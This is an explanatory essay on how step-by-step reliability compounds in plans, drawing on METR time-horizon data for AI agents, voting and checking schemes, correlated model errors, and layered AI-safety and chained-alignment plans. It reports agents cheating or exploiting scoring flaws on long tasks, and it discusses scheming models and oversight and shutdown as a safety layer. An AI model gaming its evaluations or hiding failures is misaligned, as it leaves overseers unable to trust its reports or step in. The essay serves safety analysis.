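A planner can check whether each step is required by imagining that it fails while everything else goes well. If the plan could still succeed, multiplying by that step's reliability alone understates the plan's chance of success. In the gas-leak plan, for example, the automatic valve isn't required if a worker can sometimes close the pipe by hand. If the worker succeeds in half the cases where the valve fails, the chance of shutting off the gas rises from 90% to 95%, and the plan's overall chance of success rises from 73% to 77%.

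Checking that the estimates are conditional takes more imagination. Before estimating a step, the planner should describe what the world would look like if all the earlier steps had worked, and why they might have worked. It may be easier to imagine a few worlds, calculate the plan's chance of success in each, and average the results weighted by how likely each world is, as in the example of the competent and incompetent worlds. The planner then doesn't have to adjust the estimate for every step to account for every earlier success.

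The averaging relies on the law of total probability, which makes the overall chance of an event equal to its chance in each possible case, weighted by how likely that case is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgments of seven leading AI models followed this law. The most consistent model did about 4.5 times better than the least consistent, and persistent inconsistency was a sign that a model's answers were wrong. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. Planners can check their own estimates in the same way by estimating the whole plan's chance of success directly before they multiply the chances for each step. If they get 80% one way and 30% the other, at least one of the estimates is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

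Planners can check whether they have counted the other routes by listing what would have to happen for the plan to fail and estimating the chance of that separately. The chances of success and failure must add up to 100%. If the requirements for survival multiply to 5% and the requirements for disaster multiply to 3%, the other 92% is unaccounted for, and the planners have either missed some routes or used estimates that are too low.

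## Does the risk stay the same at every step? Evidence from AI agents on long tasks

In the formula P = pⁿ, every step has the same chance of failing, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard rate*. If it changes during the plan, a planner who measures the first step's reliability and raises it to the nth power can overestimate or underestimate the plan's chance of success. Suppose the first of ten steps fails 10% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, the plan succeeds 35% of the time. It succeeds 63% of the time if each step is a fifth less likely to fail than the one before, and 4% of the time if each is a fifth more likely to fail.

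There is little data on how the hazard rate of real plans changes, because people rarely carry out the same kind of plan hundreds of times at many different lengths. With AI agents, researchers can collect such data. They can give the agents tasks that take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, repeat each task several times, and measure how quickly the success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

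### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known data come from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which it usually finds by paying several professionals to try. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

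A 10-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that it means the agent can work alone for 10 hours. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, with a doubling time of about 129 days in METR's later data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file for agents released between November 2025 and April 2026:

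| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

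The margins of error are wide. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent agents such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

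### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of T:

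Chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the formula pⁿ with each minute of human work counted as a step. An agent with a 10-hour horizon gets through each minute of work 99.88% of the time.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. It would get through both days only a quarter of the time.

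AI agents can be very reliable only on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a 70th. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

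Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He saw no reason in the data to assume anything more complicated than a constant hazard rate, though he didn't claim the rate was exactly constant.

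The ratio of METR's published 80% and 50% horizons tests whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the 2025 study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratios for all six later agents are also below 32%, most by a wider margin, so these agents do worse on short tasks than their half-lives imply.

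### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the *Weibull curve*, which engineers also use to describe how machines wear out. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

Chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's formula. It rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

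Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the tasks. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a formula with an extra parameter can always fit the data at least as well.

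For a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the three values of k give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With a falling hazard rate, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the constant-hazard model predicts. It completes 40-hour tasks about three times as often, but its 99% horizon is about half a minute instead of about 9 minutes, so it is 99% reliable only on very short tasks.

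Agents have improved mainly because their hazard rate has fallen at every length, while k has hardly changed. If both trends continue, agents will reach high reliability later than they would if the hazard rate were constant within each task. With a constant rate, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, or a little over two years at 129 days per doubling. With k = 0.6, the lag is about ten doublings, or more than three and a half years.

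### How little the data reveal about 99% reliability

METR itself uses a *log-logistic* curve, which bends differently at the ends:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls. According to Ord, this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon can be 20 times longer. For the agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon, that would raise the 99% horizon from half a minute to about ten minutes, close to the constant-hazard figure. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

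In a research note, METR (2026) compared eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Several, including the Weibull, predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The curves disagree more as the required reliability rises because short tasks provide few failures to fit them to.

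The hazard rate falls under each of the rival curves. With a log-logistic curve, it falls throughout if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true for all six agents in METR's data file. The curves differ on how much risk remains on very short tasks.

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and a few of these failures strongly affect the answer. When METR's researcher replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Both horizons changed because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks.

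One of METR's alternatives capped success at 99.5% on any task, however short. The cap was inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries. An agent with this cap would have no 99.9% horizon, and its chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row would be at most about 95%. Splitting the work into smaller steps would then add risk, because each extra step would carry at least a 0.5% chance of failure.

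METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why the risk seems to fall

METR compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. It doesn't measure how the risk changes during a single task, so a falling hazard rate in its data doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes safer as it works.

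The same pattern appears if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, carry a 2% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 30% risk. The agent completes 84% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant across all tasks, it would complete 17% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 42%, nearly all of them from the easier half. An analyst who fitted one curve to all the tasks would find a falling hazard rate, even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The earlier example of competent and incompetent worlds works the same way.

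Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the chance of success depends on more than the system and the task's length. They looked at 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If only those two factors mattered, all of a system's attempts at the same task should have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

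They also estimated how difficult each task was for AI, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks should complete only about 21% of 30-minute ones, because they are 15 times as long and 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.21. If the two are equally difficult, it should complete about 90% of both. In that range, the time a person takes is evidently a poor measure of how many risky steps a task contains.

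Errors in the task lengths can also make the hazard rate seem to fall. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals take between a third and three times the task's true length. Some hard tasks are therefore grouped with the short ones and some easy tasks with the long ones, which flattens the curve. By METR's very rough estimate, correcting for this would lower the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would then rise from 10% to 17% of its 50% horizon, still well below the 32% expected if the hazard rate were constant.

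If every task length were off by the same factor, k would stay the same but the horizons would change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The more hopeful explanation is that agents find and repair their own mistakes, but this makes the hazard rate fall only if longer tasks give them more chances to catch earlier mistakes. An agent that errs at 5% of steps and immediately fixes four-fifths of its errors has a lower but still constant hazard rate of 1% per step. If it instead had a 50% chance of catching each outstanding error at every later step, it would complete about 90% of both 10-step and 100-step tasks, because only errors near the end would be likely to survive. With no repair, the figures would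 be about 60% and 0.6%.

People may be better at this than AI agents. In the 2025 data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply that they completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also noted that the human results combine people of different ability. Combining them produces a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate is constant, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is weak evidence about recovery.

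If the explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty, early success suggests that the plan is one of the easier ones, but it doesn't make a hard plan more likely to succeed. If the explanation is that agents repair their mistakes, even a hard plan benefits, provided the mistakes can still be undone when the agent finds them. An agent that releases a dangerous system at step three, for example, can't correct the error at step eight.

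### When errors cause more errors

An agent's mistakes can also make later steps riskier. A language model generates each new word from the text so far, including its own earlier work, so its mistakes become part of the input for later steps.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving language models a long, simple task in which they looked up numbers and kept a running total. The models were given the plan and the knowledge they needed, so only the execution could go wrong. They became less accurate as the steps went on, partly because they made more mistakes when the record of their earlier work contained mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before answering greatly reduced it.

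This result is compatible with Hamilton's, because METR records only whether an agent completed the whole task. Errors that cause more errors also don't lower the chance of success when any single error ruins the plan, because the first one has already ruined it. An agent that errs at 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, even if its error rate rises to 5% after the first mistake. The higher rate does raise the average number of mistakes, from 1 to about 2.5.

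The effect matters most for plans that rely on repair, because an agent that has just made a mistake is worse at judging its own work. For a strict chain, a general loss of accuracy over many steps is worse, because it also raises the chance of the first error.

### What task success can show about a safety plan

A falling hazard rate could make a long safety plan easier than pⁿ implies, depending on whether the plan resembles one long task or a series of separate ones. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and its time horizons don't apply to the whole set.

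At k = 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour horizon completes half of all ten-hour tasks and 84% of one-hour tasks. If a plan consists of ten one-hour tasks whose results are independent, the agent completes all ten only 18% of the time, compared with 50% under constant hazard. The planner therefore has to measure the success rate of each step at that step's own length and multiply the rates, rather than use the success rate for a single task as long as the whole plan.

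METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but an error of that size would matter more than the choice between curves.

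Much of a safety plan is work that can't be checked automatically, such as deciding whether a test would reveal a dangerous system. The November 2026 update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's failure on checkable tasks is therefore a good reason not to rely on it for similar safety work, but success on those tasks is a much weaker reason to trust it.

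On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring or otherwise cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. In a safety plan, an agent that fakes a step has failed it, and may also have hidden the failure from people who could have intervened.

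## How far checks, retries and backups lower the requirement

In a strict chain, every step must be very reliable because nothing corrects a failure. If someone checks each step and can repeat it, each attempt can be much less reliable. Oakland's officials, for example, could ask again after a refusal. Planners can also lower the requirement by running several attempts side by side or keeping a backup plan ready.

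### Checking a step and redoing it

Suppose each attempt at a step works with chance p and fails with chance q, which is 1 − p. A check catches a share d of the failures, and whenever it does, the people running the plan redo the step. Call the chance that the step ends correctly R. Either the first attempt works, or it fails, the check catches the failure, and the step starts again with the same chance R of ending correctly:

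R = p + q × d × R

Solving for R gives:

R = p/(1 − qd)

If a step succeeds 95% of the time (p) and a check catches 90% of failures (d), retrying after each caught failure raises the step's reliability (R) to 0.95/0.955, or 99.5%. A plan with 24 such steps succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 29% without the check.

| Share of failures caught | Reliability of each step | Success over 24 steps |
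|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 54% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99% |

If a step is retried whenever a check catches a failure, only the failures the check misses remain. For a 90% chance of completing 24 steps, each step must be 99.56% reliable. With a check that catches 90% of failures, each attempt needs to succeed only 95.8% of the time, so attempts can fail almost ten times as often.

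The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, that a new attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that the check never rejects good work. Wrongly rejecting good work matters least when the step is easy to repeat. If the check also rejected a tenth of good work, the plan's chance of success would fall only from 88% to 87%.

Steps that fail on every attempt are a bigger problem. In the business tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of 507 on all 20 attempts. Retrying such a step can be dangerous, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check. If the check misses one failure in ten, ten attempts at a step that always fails have a 65% chance of producing a wrong result that passes. Planners therefore need to limit retries.

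When the check catches a failure, the people in charge could also stop the whole plan. For the 24-step plan with the 90% check, the two policies give:

| Response to a caught failure | Plan finishes correctly | Plan stops early | A failure goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the plan | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| Redo the step | 88% | 0% | 12% |

Redoing steps makes the plan three times as likely to finish, but it also makes an unnoticed failure more likely because the plan runs for longer. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for an achievement chain, but not for a safety chain if stopping is harmless and an unnoticed failure means disaster.

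### Voting and common causes

Sometimes nobody can check a result directly, but several people or machines can attempt the same step and compare answers. With three independent attempts, the majority is right if all three work or exactly two do:

Chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²q

At p = 95%, this success rate is 99.3% per step, and all 24 steps of a plan succeed 84% of the time. A single retry per step with the 90% check gives the same result.

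Now suppose that a tenth of each attempt's failures have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that misleads all three voters. All three then fail together on 0.5% of steps. When the cases in which two fail separately are included, each step is 98.9% reliable, and the plan's chance of success falls from 84% to 77%.

More voters help much less when some failures have a common cause. Five independent voters would raise the plan's chance of success to 97%. If every voter makes the same mistake on 0.5% of steps, five voters raise it only to 87%, and no number of voters could raise it above 89%.

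### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of voting called *reliability amplification*. He hoped to build capable AI systems by combining many decisions of a weaker one, but errors add up across those decisions. The voting is meant to bring the error rate back down.

In his scheme, three copies of the system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being bad, at least two are bad about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random in those cases would leave the failure rate at 1%, so the scheme helps only if good copies can recognise a bad proposal. If they reject bad proposals nine times out of ten,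 the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

Christiano pointed out several ways this is harder than ordinary voting. A question may have 99 good answers and one bad one, so good copies rarely give the same answer and can't outvote a bad copy. In a series of decisions, the copy that wins the first vote may have a plan that the others don't know how to continue. A bad copy much more intelligent than the good ones could also persuade them.

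Voting makes failure more likely on inputs where the system usually fails. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time on average. If it has the same 5% chance of failure on every input, a majority vote over three runs reduces the rate to 0.7%. If it instead fails 80% of the time on one input in 16 and never on the others, the majority is wrong on those difficult inputs 90% of the time, and the vote raises the average failure rate from 5% to 5.6%.

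Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. The aim is to make inputs that cause bad behaviour harder to find. He suggested splitting each input into small pieces, so that no copy has to look at the whole, but later wrote that this method could not work on its own.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has since let AI models complete a very long chain of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made roughly one error per 1,000 moves, so it had practically no chance of finishing without help.

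The researchers gave each move to a separate call of the model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a vote is right, k is the required lead, and there is only one wrong alternative, then:

Chance that the right answer wins = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. If p were 99%, the chain would succeed 34% of the time with a lead of three and 99% of the time with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long chains need few extra votes per step. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

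Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move had one correct answer, so a program could count identical votes. The program counted them before each move, so wrong votes did no harm. The moves were also similar in difficulty. When the model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times.

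Some errors still had shared causes. One move needed 18 votes, for no apparent reason. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance.

Voting worked much less well on a shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on a game in which two rows of checkers swap places. The model o4-mini finished 16% of games with 12 checkers on each side (168 moves) and none with 13 (195 moves). It was nearly always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only reinforced the wrong answer. These errors often happened because the model miscounted a long row of identical pieces.

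Pushkin and Abbé improved the result by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes on a move disagreed. They also counted predictions that started from the previous position, because a model that failed when it started at a hard move could sometimes get that move right when it started earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved the 195-move puzzle 76% of the time, but it generated almost five times as much text as with ordinary voting.

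### Using different models

The hard moves differed between models, which suggests using different models as voters. But different models often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so more accurate voters may also be less independent.

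Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much such agreement reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth:

Effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. People disagree on many of the questions, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so the models may share fewer errors on clearer questions.

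A voting panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote doesn't show which one.

If every model is wrong about a question, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems and has an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 8.1%. Adding models that fail the same problems would not reduce this share, just as adding voters could not remove the 0.5% in the voting example.

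Shared errors also weaken a check in which one model inspects another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and found that up to 37% of the claims both accepted were false. If e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

Chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

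Suppose one model gets 5% of steps wrong and a second model, which checks it, gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 10% of the first model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the checker misses 43%, and the 24-step plan's chance of success falls from 88% to 59%. These figures are only a rough guide because the models in the experiment judged fixed claims, not each other's work.

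Pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. When the researchers judged claims by reading the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, mixing families raised that share slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

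### Backups for a whole plan

Backups can also protect against the failure of a whole plan. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Humanity perishes, or loses the power to control its destiny, only if all four fail.

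To estimate the chance that every layer of protection fails, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together each layer's chance of failing given that all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. How much the second company helps depends on how likely it is to send a boat if the first one doesn't.

| View | Scientific barriers work | Ban works | AI's goals are safe | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
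|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most hope for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most hope for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The numbers illustrate different opinions and don't come from data. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the pessimist's chance of failure for each layer is only nine times as high. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable because each layer faces serious obstacles, and they put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. Someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the first two layers works would need to see more than a 75% chance that at least one of the last two works, if the first two fail, to get the chance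 of destruction below 5%.

As with Soares's list, multiplying gives the right answer only if each estimate is conditional on the earlier outcomes. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful, with each layer working 80% of the time, or careless, with each working 20% of the time. Each layer then works half the time on average, and multiplying gives the moderate optimist's 6.25%. But the actual chance that all four fail is 20.6%, nearly all of it from the careless case.

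One layer's success can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since a given accident might do great harm without leading to a ban.

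Developers' plans for making AI safe can have alternative routes too. A plan that depends on eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, has a 43% chance of success. A second route with eight conditions of its own would raise this to 68%, and a third to 82%. If two routes shared four of their eight conditions, the chance would be only 58%. Google's safety plan of April 2025 includes an alternative of this kind. Google tries to train models that don't pursue harmful goals, and to limit the damage if a model pursues them anyway.

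### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Backups for AI safety help much less if the same circumstances defeat all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, the same as one technique alone. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten, they would all fail together about 1% of the time, or 100 million times as often as if their failures were independent.

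Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training methods. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In another, an AI does the rating by following written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if AI abilities jumped suddenly or rose far beyond human level, if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing one. Using all three together therefore adds less protection than using three techniques that don't share these weaknesses.

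Other combinations look better. According to Dung and Mai, *debate* and *representation engineering* together avoid almost all the shared weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai note that both could fail if a model carried its training over to new situations in a dangerous way. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice or can be combined with current training methods.

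Dung and Mai base their comparison on theoretical arguments and call it exploratory. Two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together, and they do not estimate how often each condition would occur. Their comparison is more useful for choosing which techniques to combine than for judging how safe the combination would be.

### Noticing failures in time

Catching a failure helps only if people can still prevent irreversible harm, so the share d in the check-and-retry formula must leave out failures that the check catches too late. If the check catches 90% of failures but catches half of those only after the harm is irreversible, d is 45%. The 24-step plan then succeeds 50% of the time, not 88%.

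Developers can often check a step before it takes effect. Reviewers can read a program before anyone runs it, as Meyerson's system counted the votes before making each move. Checking first doesn't work for failures that appear only in use, such as an AI system that behaves well in every test and badly after its release. For those failures, safety depends on whether people can detect the behaviour and shut the system down before it does irreversible harm.

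Backups for whole plans also have deadlines. A ban on dangerous AI must take effect before anyone builds such a system, and oversight can make up for failed alignment only if people discover an AI's goals while they can still disable it.

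## Plans in which each AI system aligns or oversees the next

People may eventually be unable to check the work of AI systems far more capable than they are. Some researchers therefore propose aligning such systems in a chain, where people align the first capable system themselves and each system then helps them align a slightly stronger successor.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the plan, which starts with a system called Agent 0. At each stage, many copies of the current agent and a team of human researchers work out how to align the next agent. They then estimate the chance that the new agent is not *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developers put the new agent to work, partly on assessing its successor. The humans do a smaller share of the research at each stage.

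In these plans, each generation of AI is a step in a safety chain, and a step can fail in two ways. If the team knows it can't find a way to align the next agent, the developers can stop. If the team wrongly believes it has succeeded, the developers will release a dangerous system and may put that system in charge of the next step.

AI systems can already do some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 reduced known faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. But the researchers had chosen in advance the tests that decided whether a repair worked. When each AI system aligns the next, someone also has to judge whether the tests measure the right thing in a system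 more capable than any before it.

### The case that each link is small

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* in reply to the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction. He argues that nobody needs to align a system vastly more intelligent than themselves, because each generation only has to align a slightly more capable one, which is much like the problem people face now. The overseers become more capable along with the systems they oversee, so the later steps need not be much harder than the first.

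Clymer thinks the first system has to follow instructions reliably on AI research projects that would take a human expert about a year, but doesn't have to be safe with unlimited power. Developers could then ask it to build a second system that they can trust with two-year projects, and ask that system to build a third that they can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. The plan works only if a human expert could build the second system within about a year.

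A weaker system could train a stronger one by, for example, having many copies of itself grade the stronger one's work together, or by asking it to predict the outcomes of past events without showing it the answers. Clymer calls the hoped-for result a "basin of instruction following", in which systems that follow instructions fairly well build systems that follow them better.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this plan in their book. They argue that an AI no more capable than a human could not solve the alignment problem, and that people could not trust a more capable one until somebody had solved it. Clymer replies that thousands of copies of a one-year research agent might together be capable enough. He sees no strong reason why an agent that followed instructions on research projects in training would stop doing so on similar projects afterwards, but accepts that it might be scheming.

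### Greenblatt's conditions for deferring to AI

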